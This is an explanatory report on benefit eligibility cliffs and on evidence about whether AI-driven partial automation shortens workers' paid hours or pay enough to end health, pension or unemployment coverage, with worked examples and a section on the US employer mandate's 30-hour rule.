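# Partial automation and benefit eligibility thresholds: how falling hours or pay can end health, pension and unemployment coverage

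## What an eligibility cliff is and how falling hours or pay can reach one

An eligibility cliff is a point at which a small change in a person's hours or income causes a large change in benefits. Economists also call it a notch. Cliffs occur in health insurance, pensions and unemployment insurance because many of these programmes cover only people who work a minimum number of hours or earn a minimum amount. A worker who falls one hour short can lose the whole benefit, even if that hour would have paid only $20.

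Partial automation, in which technology takes over some of a job's tasks and a person still does the rest, can bring a worker to an eligibility cliff. Suppose software starts processing an insurer's routine claims and leaves its two clerks with only the disputed ones. The insurer might fill the freed hours with other work, dismiss one clerk and keep the other full time, or keep both and shorten their week. In the last case, the clerks keep their jobs but may no longer qualify for programmes designed around a longer week.

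For example, a worker might earn $20 an hour, be on the payroll 52 weeks a year, and see their hours fall in stages from 36 a week to 15.

| Hours a week | Hours a year | Pay a year |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1,872 | $37,440 |
| 28 | 1,456 | $29,120 |
| 18 | 936 | $18,720 |
| 15 | 780 | $15,600 |

Pay falls in proportion to hours, so at 15 hours the worker has about 42% of the original wage income. A benefit with an eligibility threshold stays at its full value until the worker's hours or pay fall below the threshold, and then it ends completely.

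Pay can also fall while hours hold steady. If the employer kept the 36-hour week but cut the hourly rate to $15.56 because it considered the remaining tasks less valuable, the worker would earn roughly the same $29,120 a year as on 28 hours a week at $20. That cut could take the worker below an earnings threshold but not an hours threshold.

### Thresholds, tapers and look-back periods

A minimum threshold is the hours or earnings a person must reach to qualify for a benefit, and a maximum threshold is the income a person must stay under. The US Saver's Credit, a tax credit for retirement saving, had a clear maximum threshold, which the economist Joel Slemrod uses as an example in *Buenas notches* (2013). A married couple with an income of $30,000 got back 50% of up to $2,000 in retirement deposits, while a couple with $30,001 got back 20%, so one extra dollar of income could cost a couple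 $600.

A taper reduces or increases a benefit gradually as income or hours change. For example, a $3,000 benefit that falls by 30 cents for each extra dollar earned runs out only after $10,000 of extra pay. Income tax brackets are also gradual, though many people think they are cliffs. The higher rate applies only to income within the higher bracket, so moving up a bracket never lowers take-home pay by itself. Slemrod estimates from his own classes that at least half of undergraduates starting a public finance course believe it can.

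The effective marginal tax rate is the share of an extra dollar earned that a person loses to taxes and reduced benefits. It measures cliffs and tapers on the same scale. If a benefit falls by 30 cents for each extra dollar and income tax takes another 20 cents, the rate is 50%. At a maximum threshold, the rate exceeds 100% because the person loses more than they gain. ASPE's *Effective Marginal Tax Rates/Benefit Cliffs*, a summary of research by the US health department's policy office, gives a median rate of 51% for households with children just above the federal poverty line, which the government sets each year by household size. Most of those households therefore face steep tapers, but not necessarily a cliff.

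Eligibility also depends on the look-back period, the stretch of past months or years over which an agency or insurer adds up hours or earnings. In unemployment insurance, this is called the base period. Almost all US states use the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters before a claim, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Monetary Entitlement*, a guide to state rules, and this can leave a gap of up to six months between the end of the base period and the claim. If the $20 worker spends half a year at 36 hours a week and then half a year at 18, the worker has 18 hours under a test of the current week but 1,404 hours, an average of 27 a week, under a test of the whole year. A long look-back period therefore delays the loss of eligibility after a cut in hours, but it also means the short weeks still count after the hours return.

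### Why governments and insurers use thresholds

The plainest reason for using a cutoff is administrative cost. An official or a payroll department only needs to establish which side of the cutoff a person is on, and people far from it have nothing to dispute. Slemrod gives the example of grading a class, where marks out of 100 give every student a reason to complain, while letter grades give a reason only to students near a boundary, though those students complain more vigorously.

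Another reason is that maximum thresholds direct public money to people with low incomes. A taper can do that too, but a gentle one must also pay something to people with higher incomes. Bandoch, Dunn and colleagues (2025) object to that expense in *Stranded by the Safety Net*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, though they also call for reforms to reduce cliffs.

Minimum thresholds usually select people by their connection to paid work. Every US state requires people claiming unemployment insurance to have earned a certain amount, worked for a certain time, or both. The U.S. Department of Labor describes past employment as an imperfect proxy for "attachment to the labor market". *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Monetary Eligibility Definitions*, from the US workers' advocacy group NELP, objects more strongly that the tests exclude many low-paid, temporary and part-time workers.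 If partial automation cuts someone's week from 36 hours to 15 and they still turn up every week, their connection to work is as steady as before, but a test of total hours or earnings measures the quantity of work, which has fallen by more than half.

Insurers also use eligibility thresholds to limit what economists call adverse selection. If people could join a scheme at any time, those who expected to claim soon would be the keenest to join. Premiums would rise, healthier or more secure members would leave, and premiums would rise again. Requiring a substantial amount of work makes it harder for people to join only when they expect to claim soon.

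Sweden offers direct evidence that people sort themselves in this way. Workers there have basic unemployment cover and can choose to buy more. In *Risk-based Selection in Unemployment Insurance*, Landais, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) found that the risk of unemployment was more than twice as high among those who bought the extra cover. The finding supports some barrier to joining late. It does not show that the barrier should be a minimum number of hours, since compulsory membership, the remedy that Landais and colleagues examine, deals with the same problem.

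### Why the direction of crossing matters

Most research on benefit cliffs concerns people whose incomes are rising. ASPE defines the effective marginal tax rate as the share of *new* earnings offset by benefit reductions. The Atlanta Fed's *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes a cliff as occurring when career advancement lifts a family above an income limit, and follows a hypothetical single mother in Tennessee as her pay goes up. Bandoch and colleagues also describe benefits that fall too abruptly as earnings rise. The policy concern in this work is that people turn down hours or promotions. The Atlanta Fed reports that more than one in five US workers who receive public benefits said in a national survey that they had done something like this.

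For a worker who loses hours, the main danger is falling below a minimum threshold. A maximum threshold may even help, because a lower income can qualify the worker for means-tested benefits, which are reserved for people with low incomes. Benefits that taper off as earnings rise can also increase as earnings fall. If a household faces an effective marginal tax rate of 51%, and the same rules apply when its earnings fall, losing a dollar of earnings costs it about 49 cents. The household gets this protection only if it already receives the benefits or successfully applies for them.

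So one cut in hours can end one benefit and start another. Simply reversing the estimates in the cliff literature would not give the net effect, because they mostly cover programmes that workers might gain when their hours or pay fall.

### The geometry of a cliff

The two kinds of threshold also have different effects on people who just miss qualifying. For example, ignoring taxes, a benefit worth $6,000 a year might go only to people who earn no more than $20,800 a year, which is 20 hours a week at $20 an hour. Or it might go only to people who work at least 20 hours a week.

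| Hours a week | Pay a year | Pay plus benefit: maximum of $20,800 | Pay plus benefit: minimum of 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | $19,760 | $25,760 | $19,760 |
| 20 | $20,800 | $26,800 | $26,800 |
| 21 | $21,840 | $21,840 | $27,840 |
| 26 | $27,040 | $27,040 | $33,040 |

Under the maximum threshold, a person who goes from 20 hours to 21 works more and ends up with $4,960 less. They remain worse off than at 20 hours until pay alone reaches $26,800, at nearly 26 hours. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012), a study of income tax in Pakistan, calls this kind of range strictly dominated because a person in it could have both more money and more free time by moving back to the threshold. No preference between work and leisure would justify staying, but many taxpayers in the study's data stayed in such ranges.

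The dominated range is B ÷ (1 − t) dollars wide, where B is the benefit lost at the line and t is the ordinary tax rate. This is the extra pay needed to make up the loss, since each extra dollar of pay adds 1 − t dollars to income. For a $6,000 benefit, the range is $6,000 wide with no tax and $7,500 wide with a 20% tax.

A minimum threshold produces no such range. A person working 19 hours a week has $7,040 a year less than at 20 hours, but also has one more free hour each week. The twentieth hour brings in $135.38, made up of the $20 wage and $115.38, the weekly value of the whole benefit. Giving it up is a bad trade for nearly everyone, but it doesn't leave a person strictly worse off, since someone caring for a sick parent might value the free hour at least that much.

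Kleven and Waseem note an asymmetry in their model. If tax jumps up at a threshold, even people unwilling to adjust their work in response to tax rates would move back to the threshold. If tax falls there, which is equivalent to gaining a benefit, those people would stay where they are. Anyone who does respond moves up from below the threshold by working more.

This assumes that people choose their hours. If a worker could have worked 19 hours a week but preferred 20, an employer who cuts that hour leaves the worker worse off by the worker's own judgment. A larger cut that crosses the same imaginary 20-hour minimum also ends the benefit, so the worker loses more than the pay for those hours. Going from 28 hours to 18 reduces hours by 36% but combined pay and benefits by 47%, from $35,120 to $18,720. A further cut from 18 hours to 15 reduces only pay, by $3,120, because the benefit has already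 ended.

Real programmes can combine a taper with a minimum threshold. Under earlier British rules, lone parents on Income Support who earned more than £20 a week gained nothing from extra hours until they reached 16 hours a week, when they could claim Working Tax Credit. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Lone parents and 'mini-jobs'* concluded that the tax and benefit system was significantly affecting the hours these parents worked. A parent whose hours fell from 16 to 15 a week lost eligibility for the credit. For those on Income Support, further cuts in hours then made no difference to their income until their earnings fell to £20 a week.

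Slemrod draws on a 1971 result by James Mirrlees, under which the best income tax schedule always has a marginal rate between 0% and 100%. Both kinds of cliff in the example above fall outside that range. The effective rate is 577% between 20 and 21 hours under the maximum threshold, and minus 577% between 19 and 20 hours under the minimum threshold. Mirrlees's result assumes that a government can shape the schedule freely and at no administrative cost. Slemrod therefore concludes that notches are inferior unless their low administrative cost or their visibility to the public makes up for the distortion.

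### Workers and employers on opposite sides of the line

If the employer pays for the $6,000 benefit, the twentieth hour costs it $135.38 a week, the same amount the worker gains. The worker therefore wants to be above the minimum threshold, while the employer wants the worker below it, and in many jobs the employer sets the schedule. The cliff can also make it worth buying technology that wage savings alone would not justify. Software that replaces one hour of work for $100 a week costs more than the $20 wage it saves, but less than the $135.38 the employer saves if that hour triggers the benefit.

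In textbook theory, the employer could resolve this conflict by lowering wages to cover the benefit, and it would then not matter who formally paid for it. Here the wage would have to fall by $5.77 an hour for someone working 20 hours but not at all for someone working 19, which would be hard to justify to two colleagues doing the same job.

In *Does Statutory Incidence Matter?*, Hargaden and Roantree (2019) tested the textbook claim that it makes no difference whether the employer or the employee legally owes a tax. They studied Irish social insurance contributions, which jumped at different pay levels for employees and employers. In 2007 an employee whose pay passed €339 a week owed another €8.48 a week, and the employer owed another €8.01 once pay passed €356. Employers sent both sums to the tax authority. Earnings responded clearly to the employees' thresholds and very little to the employers',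 so an employer with a financial reason to keep someone's pay below a threshold will not necessarily act on it, at least in the short run. But the Irish charges came to about 2.5% of pay or less, while the imaginary benefit is worth 29% of pay at the threshold.

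## Whether AI reduces hours and pay or removes whole jobs

When AI saves a worker time, it can push them below an eligibility threshold only if the employer keeps them on but cuts their paid hours or hourly rate. Research up to November 2026 gives good evidence that AI saves some working time, and reasonable evidence that employers have hired fewer young people into jobs that AI can partly do. It gives much less evidence that employers are cutting the weekly hours of existing workers.

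### From saved time to a shorter paid week

Suppose an insurer receives 72 routine claims a week and each takes a clerk one hour. Two clerks working 36 hours each can process them all. If software cuts the time per claim by 20%, the claims take 57.6 hours. The insurer is still paying for 72 hours at this point, so 14.4 are spare.

If the insurer attracts more customers and claims rise to 90 a week, the clerks are fully busy again. Output has to rise by 25% to absorb a 20% saving in time. If claims stay at 72, the clerks might work more slowly or take on new tasks, such as checking the software's decisions. Paid hours fall only if the insurer stops paying for the spare time. It could cut both clerks to 28.8 hours, or keep one on 36 and cut the other to 21.6.

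The insurer could also cut the clerks' hourly pay without changing their hours. Whether it can depends on which tasks the software takes over, according to an argument by Autor and Thompson that Ahn and Carollo (2026) summarise in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*. If software does the expert tasks, more people can do the rest, so wages tend to fall while employment rises. If it does the simple tasks, the remaining work takes more expertise, so wages tend to rise while employment falls. Pay could therefore move in opposite directions in two occupations where AI does the same share of the work.

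How long the spare time lasts depends partly on how fast output can grow. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model a whole economy in which AI makes existing production cheaper and also makes new products worth developing. If firms could expand at once, automation would not reduce total paid hours. When expansion takes time, hours fall first and recover later. In the model, a sudden jump in AI efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6%, while the same gain spread over seven years, which is closer to the actual pace of adoption, cuts them by a quarter of a percent. Esposito and Zhang measure total hours, so the same fall could come from many slightly shorter weeks or from a few lost jobs.

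### Why employers cut jobs, hours or hiring

Costs that an employer pays per person regardless of hours, such as training and a health plan, give employers a reason to dismiss some workers rather than cut everyone's hours. Suppose three clerks at an insurer work 36 hours a week each, and software reduces their combined work from 108 hours a week to 72. The insurer could keep two of them full time or put all three on 24 hours. At $20 an hour, wages come to $1,440 a week either way. But if the fixed costs are $6,000 a year per clerk, keeping all three costs about $115 a week more than keeping two.

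An hours threshold, such as the 30-hour rule in US job-based health insurance, can reverse this, because shortening all three weeks could free the insurer from paying for the health plan.

Employers have more reason to keep workers whose skills are scarce. If the insurer dismisses the third clerk and needs one again six months later, it has to recruit and train a replacement. Suppose that costs $6,000, while keeping the clerk on short hours for those six months costs $3,000 in insurance and other fixed costs. Keeping the clerk is then cheaper on average if the insurer thinks the chance of needing the clerk again is above 50%.

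When US part-time work rose in late 2025, James Knightley, chief international economist at the bank ING, suggested that businesses were cutting hours because they remembered the cost of rehiring in 2022 and hoped to return people to full time in 2026 (S&P Global, 2025). He called this "a hoarding argument". He was talking about weak business conditions, however. If software takes over tasks permanently, an employer has less reason to expect the old hours to come back, and shorter weeks may only postpone a dismissal.

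Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, argue that firms may at first keep their headcount and change how much and how intensively people work, because employers are unsure what AI can do and hiring costs money. If they are right, shorter hours should appear before job losses.

But firms have another cautious option, which is to stop hiring. If one clerk in ten leaves each year, an employer can shrink the team by 10% without paying severance or cutting anyone's hours, so the remaining workers keep their coverage. The freeze instead harms applicants, who have no coverage from that employer to lose, and it can do a lot of damage to young people's prospects.

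### Where the saved time goes

The most direct evidence on idle time comes from South Korea, where Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers online in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. They asked for actual working hours, excluding breaks and idle time, and how generative AI had changed the time each main task took. Working time was down by 3.8% among people who had used AI for work in the previous week, and by 1.4% across the whole workforce, including people who did not use AI. About half the users saved almost no time, while a small group reported savings of more than 20%.

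People who saved more time did not produce more; the correlation between time savings and changes in output was 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that workers spent the saved time mainly on leisure during the working day. That may be slightly too strong, because leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time at work, so other tasks probably took up some of the saving. The figures are also based on people's memories of how they worked before AI.

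Suh and Oh measured active work, not paid hours, so the 3.8% reduction they found is not a cut in paid hours, though it may be an early sign of one. An employer who notices that a 36-hour job now contains 34 or 35 hours of work could raise the workload or shorten the week, which gives employees a reason not to mention it. A single survey cannot show whether employers are starting to respond.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are especially likely to affect, including office clerks, customer support specialists and software developers. Among chatbot users, 85% said they had moved saved time to other tasks. About 8% had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots where employers had not promoted them, compared with 17% where employers encouraged their use. Some of these tasks, such as reviewing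 AI output, exist only because of the chatbots.

Experiments suggest less reorganisation of work. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, cites a trial by Dillon and colleagues in which Microsoft's Copilot assistant reduced the time people spent on email but did not change the number or mix of their tasks.

AI could also lengthen the working day. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses American time diaries from 2004 to 2023, in which each person recorded one day's activities. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the working week in occupations at the upper quartile of AI exposure lengthened by 3.75 hours relative to occupations at the lower quartile. Exposure means how closely an occupation's tasks match what AI can do, whether or not the person uses it.

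Jiang and colleagues offer several explanations for longer hours. AI can make each hour of work more valuable, which gives people a reason to work longer. It can also make employees easier to monitor. When remote work spread in 2020, hours rose more in jobs exposed to AI monitoring, but not among the self-employed, who have no boss. Workers with little bargaining power also cannot insist on taking the gains as free time. Fintech News describes preliminary research from the University of California, Berkeley, that is consistent with these explanations. At a US technology company with about 200 employees, people who used AI worked faster, took on more tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked.

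The 3.75-hour figure is questionable. It is more than twice the time that the average Korean AI user saved, and it relies on only about a year of diaries from after ChatGPT appeared. Some unemployed people also remained in the sample under their last occupation, so changes in who had a job could have affected the average. The diaries also record all time worked, whether paid or not. A salaried employee who answers messages at night works more hours without earning more, and those hours may not count toward a benefit that depends on pay.

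### What has happened to paid hours

Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to Danish administrative records of monthly hours and earnings up to December 2024. They compared how hours and pay changed after ChatGPT's release for chatbot users and for similar people who did not use chatbots, and attributed any difference to chatbot use. The estimated effects on hours, hourly wages and total earnings were all close to zero, and the confidence intervals excluded average changes larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for those who reported large productivity gains.

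Danish employers were able to make changes because hiring and firing are cheap by European standards and most workers in the 11 occupations negotiate with their employer every year. Two years was apparently enough time to reorganise tasks but not to change the average paid week.

The main evidence in the other direction comes from a US study by Dominski and Lee. They asked ChatGPT and Claude what share of each occupational task AI could perform at successive stages of its development, and turned the answers into exposure scores. They then compared US survey data from October 2022 to March 2023 with data from the same months two years later. For every ten-point rise in an occupation's exposure score, its workers' average week at their main job fell by 0.31 hours (standard error 0.15), and the share working full time fell by 0.93 percentage points (standard error 0.58). The fall in hours is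 about twice its standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the fall in full-time work is below that threshold.

The estimates are also fragile. With Claude's scores, the fall in hours shrinks to 0.18 and the fall in full-time work to 0.54 points, and neither is clearly different from zero. Without adjustments for workforce make-up and task type, the link with hours almost disappears. Dominski and Lee do not claim that AI caused the changes.

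The same ten-point rise in exposure went with a 5.6% fall in the number of people employed, while the 0.31-hour reduction is less than 1% of a 36-hour week. So even in the study that best supports the idea of shorter weeks, most of the reduction in work came from having fewer workers.

Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo used the same US household survey, with data up to May 2026. Before 2023, people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer weeks than otherwise similar people. In an occupation one standard deviation above average exposure, or more exposed than roughly five in six, the working week was 0.66 hours longer. From 2023, that gap shrank by 0.14 hours, or about eight minutes.

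They also measured adoption by the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills, and on this measure hours moved the other way. Before 2023, people worked 0.31 fewer hours for each standard deviation increase in their industry's adoption, and from 2023 that gap narrowed by 0.18 hours. If AI were shortening working weeks, the effect should be clearest where employers use it most. These results therefore show that the relationship between AI and hours changed after large language models arrived, but not that the models shortened working weeks.

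If employers generally shortened the working week, involuntary part-time work should also rise. US statistics count people in this category if they work less than 35 hours a week but want and are available for full-time work, so the $20 worker would be counted after going from 36 hours to 28. A Federal Reserve article, *Signs of Cyclical Weakness in Part-Time Employment?*, reports that the rate has risen slightly since 2023 because fewer people were finding full-time work and more were staying in part-time jobs. This suggests a shortage of full-time openings more than employers cutting full-time weeks, and the article describes it as a possible sign of a weakening economy. S&P Global notes that a government shutdown disrupted the survey, which makes the further rise in late 2025 difficult to interpret.

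### What has happened to hiring

The evidence on hiring is stronger. Ahn and Carollo found that after the end of 2022, unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points among people in occupations where AI could help with at least three quarters of the tasks, and by 0.4 points where it could help with less than half. Most of the difference came from unemployed people taking longer to find work, not from more people losing jobs. From about 2025, people in the most exposed occupations who stayed with their employer became more likely to report that their work activities had changed. Partial automation would produce such reports, but they don't show whether hours changed.

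The largest payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% from November 2022, while it grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers in their Dallas Fed study, *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, and judged the effect on overall unemployment to be slight.

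Employers reduced young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs by hiring less. The rate at which young people left these jobs fell at least as much as it did elsewhere, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised it. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to carry out tasks for them, and did not appear where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

The main ADP sample contains only full-time workers, so an employee whose hours fell from 36 to 28 could drop out of it and look the same as someone who had lost a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they included part-time and temporary workers, which suggests that a move into part-time work probably does not explain the gap. But both analyses counted people rather than hours, so they cannot show whether those who remained were working shorter weeks.

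Job advertisements show that employers are changing the content of jobs as well as the number of vacancies. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) analysed a sample of 9.4 million US postings from January 2021 to June 2025, using a language model to estimate how many tasks in each posting AI could speed up. Average exposure to AI, measured this way, fell from the third quarter of 2023. Employers advertising fewer of the exposed jobs accounted for 52% of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs for 39.5%. Partial automation therefore seems to be under way, with employers rewriting jobs around AI, but the rewritten jobs can still be full-time.

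### What has happened to pay in surviving jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Average pay can hide pay cuts if employers stop hiring low-paid beginners, so the researchers also followed people who stayed at the same firm. After inflation, their pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment. Base pay excludes bonuses, overtime, commission and tips, and an employer could cut any of these without changing base pay.

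Ahn and Carollo found a similar slowdown in hourly wages. Before 2023, wages grew 0.79 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation of exposure to AI. From 2023, that advantage fell by 0.41 points. The advantage associated with AI adoption fell by 1.57 points, from 1.82. Pay in AI-exposed jobs was still growing slightly faster than elsewhere.

Neither study found anything like a cut from $20 an hour to $15.56. Slower pay growth could still matter where the government raises a minimum earnings threshold every year, because a worker whose pay stays flat will eventually fall below it. The clearer reports of falling earnings concern freelance work such as writing and translation, where workers have no fixed hours or salary to protect them.

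### Why the findings differ

Studies of exposure to AI and studies of its actual use measure different things. Exposure studies compare occupations, so their results also reflect anything else that affected office work after 2022. They also depend on the exposure score used, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that the available scores are inconsistent with one another. Studies of use compare people or firms that adopted AI with those that did not. If AI reduces demand for a whole occupation, both groups may suffer equally, and the comparison will show no effect.

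Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. They conclude that adoption by firms is not driving the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that such comparisons are less reliable when firms cut hiring in anticipation of AI, when adoption is poorly measured, and when effects spread through the whole market. Both points are reasonable, and the existing data are not enough to show which is right. The Danish comparison is more convincing for existing workers' hours, since an employer who cuts a clerk's hours because of AI has most likely started using it.

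Results also depend on the data source. People may include unpaid work in their survey answers even when payroll records leave it out. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the government's American Community Survey.

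The studies disagree partly because they cover different periods. The time diaries end in 2023 and the Danish records in 2024, while the ADP data run to the middle of 2026, and the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured grew from 15% to 19% in the last year of those data. Employers were also starting to use AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents, so a null result for chatbots in 2024 may not hold for later years.

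AI's effect on employment is hard to separate from other changes in the economy because ChatGPT was released after US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, when employers who had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed since mid-2020. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference to their estimate of the decline since 2022, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved it. They do not present the gap as the effect of AI.

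### What the null results can rule out

A study that finds no clear effect may be too imprecise to detect one. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, tested whether this applies to studies of employment. They cite surveys from late 2024 to mid-2026 in which US workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. By these reports, each hour spent using AI saved about 0.36 hours. If employers reduced employment by the full amount of time saved, it would fall by roughly 0.36% for every 1% of working hours spent using AI.

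Meng and Chen re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, which had found no relationship between AI exposure and employment. The data were compatible with a fall in employment of up to 0.39%, or up to 0.45% in a second comparison. If employers had already converted every saved hour into lost employment, the expected fall would be 0.35%, so neither comparison could rule this out. The calculation assumes that AI use rises in proportion to exposure and that all occupations respond alike. Meng and Chen also chose some of their methods after seeing the results.

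Esposito and Zhang reach a similar position with data on jobs that US workplaces created and cut up to early 2026. They found no relationship between these changes and AI exposure. Their model predicts this result at the current pace of adoption, but they would also have found it if AI had no effect.

Even if employers had cut hours by all the time AI has saved so far, these calculations imply a loss of about 2% of working hours, which is small compared with the cuts that end a benefit. The table applies the estimates to a 36-hour week.

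| Source | What it measures | Minutes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and Oh | Working time saved by recent AI users | 82 |
| Meng and Chen | Working time saved, average US worker | 30 to 48 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Largest average change in recorded hours that the data allow | 43 |
| Dominski and Lee | Fall in hours per ten points of exposure | 19 |
| Ahn and Carollo | Fall in the extra hours of exposed workers after 2022 | 8 |
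| The $20 worker | Paid time lost in going from 36 hours to 28 | 480 |

If everyone lost the average 43 minutes, few people would fall below a threshold, because only those already close to it would cross it. But employers are unlikely to spread cuts equally. A few workers might lose a whole day while their colleagues lose nothing, and the average would hardly change.

The premise of gradual displacement is therefore plausible but has weak direct support. Employers are changing tasks within jobs, and AI is freeing some time, but no study has yet shown a substantial number of people keeping their jobs but working much shorter paid weeks because of AI. The null results do not rule this out for a minority of workers. If one in twelve Danish chatbot users had gone from 36 hours a week to 28, the average for all users would have fallen by less than 2%. The Danish estimates centre on zero, so a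 group that large is unlikely unless other users' hours rose, but a group half the size would be very hard to detect.

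## Job-based health insurance and the 30-hour rule

In the United States, a cut from 36 hours a week to 28 can end a worker's health insurance, because federal law requires larger employers to offer coverage but only for employees who work at least 30 hours a week. Almost 157 million people under 65 have insurance through an employer, according to the *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The requirement to offer coverage, usually called the employer mandate, is part of the Affordable Care Act (ACA) of 2010. It took effect in 2015 for employers with at least 100 full-time equivalent workers and in 2016 for those with 50 to 99.

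### Which employers and workers the mandate covers

The mandate applies to employers that averaged at least 50 full-time equivalent workers in the previous year. Each person who averages at least 30 hours a week counts as one. For everyone else, the employer adds up the weekly hours and divides by 30. Even and Macpherson (2015), in *The Affordable Care Act and the Growth of Involuntary Part-Time Employment*, give the example of a firm with 40 full-time workers and 60 people who work 10 hours a week. Its total is 40 + 600 ÷ 30, or 60, so it must offer insurance to the full-time workers but not to the part-time workers.

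Because part-time hours count toward an employer's size, moving people just below 30 hours barely changes it. Cutting 100 people from 30 hours a week to 29 lowers the count only from 100 to 96.7. A small firm can stay under 50 more easily by not hiring. The economist Casey Mulligan estimates that about 38,000 firms did this, resulting in some 250,000 fewer jobs, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.

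The IRS, the US tax agency that enforces the mandate, defines full-time work as an average of at least 30 hours a week, or 130 a month. Paid holidays, sick leave and other paid absences count toward these totals. At 28 hours a week, the $20 worker averages about 121 hours a month, nine short of the threshold.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 54.4980H–3* (2014) lets an employer credit salaried staff with eight hours for each day worked instead of tracking every hour. Someone who moves from five days a week to four is then credited with 32 hours and stays above the 30-hour threshold, while someone who works three days is credited with 24 and falls below it. The employer cannot use this method if it would substantially understate a person's hours, as it would for someone working three ten-hour days.

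These are minimum standards. Employers may insure people who work fewer hours, but most do not. In March 2025, 89% of full-time workers had access to medical benefits through their job, compared with 25% of part-time workers (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025). One reason is that the cost of insuring a worker does not fall with their hours. Abraham and Farber (2024), in *Health Insurance and Part-Time Employment*, add that many insurers set their own minimum hours for joining an employer's plan.

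### What an employer pays for not offering coverage

The mandate has two penalties. The first applies if an employer fails to offer coverage to at least 95% of its full-time workers and their dependents, and at least one full-time worker gets a tax credit to buy insurance on the public marketplace. The employer then owes a penalty for each full-time worker beyond the first 30, including those it insured. For 2026 the amount is $3,340 per worker, according to IFEBP's *IRS Releases Adjusted Employer Shared Responsibility Payments for 2026* (2025). It rises to $3,780 in 2027 under the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-22* (2026).

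The second penalty applies to employers that meet the 95% test but leave out some full-time workers or offer them inadequate coverage. It is $5,010 in 2026 and $5,670 in 2027 for each full-time worker who gets the tax credit as a result. The total cannot exceed what the employer would have owed under the first penalty. Coverage is inadequate if it pays less than 60% of expected medical costs or if the worker's share of the premium is too high. Thomson Reuters' *IRS Announces Indexing Adjustments for 2027 ACA Affordability and Premium Tax Credit* lists the 2027 limit on that share as 10.22% of household income. Since employers rarely know a household's income, they may use the worker's own wages instead.

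Neither penalty applies to a worker on 28 hours a week, but both are also smaller than the cost of insurance. KFF puts the average annual premium for one person at $9,804 in 2026, of which the employer pays $8,132 and the worker $1,672. An employer that dropped its plan would pay at most $3,340 per worker, although the gap is narrower after tax because premiums are deductible and penalties are not. Yet 98% of firms with 200 to 999 workers, and over 99% of larger firms, offer health benefits to at least some staff. Most of them must be doing so mainly to attract and keep workers, which gives them some reason to continue insuring a valued worker whose hours have fallen.

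### What the worker loses

If the worker earning $20 an hour went from 30 hours a week to 29 and lost coverage, they would lose $1,040 a year in pay and the employer's $8,132 contribution, a total of $9,172. The thirtieth hour of each week is therefore worth about $176. The loss would not be obvious from the payslip, because the employer would stop deducting the worker's $1,672 share of the premium and cash pay before tax would rise by $632 a year.

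The $8,132 is the employer's cost, and some workers would value the insurance at less. But the average employer contribution to a family plan is $20,832, more than two thirds of a year's pay at 29 hours.

In the running example, cutting weekly hours from 36 to 28 reduces yearly pay by $8,320 and ends the employer's $8,132 contribution. Pay and contribution together fall 36%, from $45,572 to $29,120, while hours fall 22%. The later cuts to 18 and 15 hours don't affect this benefit. If the employer had instead kept the worker at 36 hours and cut the hourly rate to $15.56, yearly pay would have been about the same, but the worker would have stayed full-time under the mandate. The 10.22% limit would then allow a premium share of up to about $2,976, well above the average.

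Workers who lose an employer's plan may still get coverage through Medicaid, the marketplace or a relative's plan. Abraham and Farber found that in 2021 full-time workers were 41 percentage points more likely than part-time workers to have insurance from their own employer, but only 3 points more likely to have insurance of any kind.

### How the look-back method delays the loss

Employers can test whether someone is full-time in two ways. Under the monthly method, they count each calendar month separately, so the $20 worker would stop being full-time in the first full month at 28 hours a week. Under the look-back method, they count hours over a longer period, which can preserve the worker's full-time status for a year or more.

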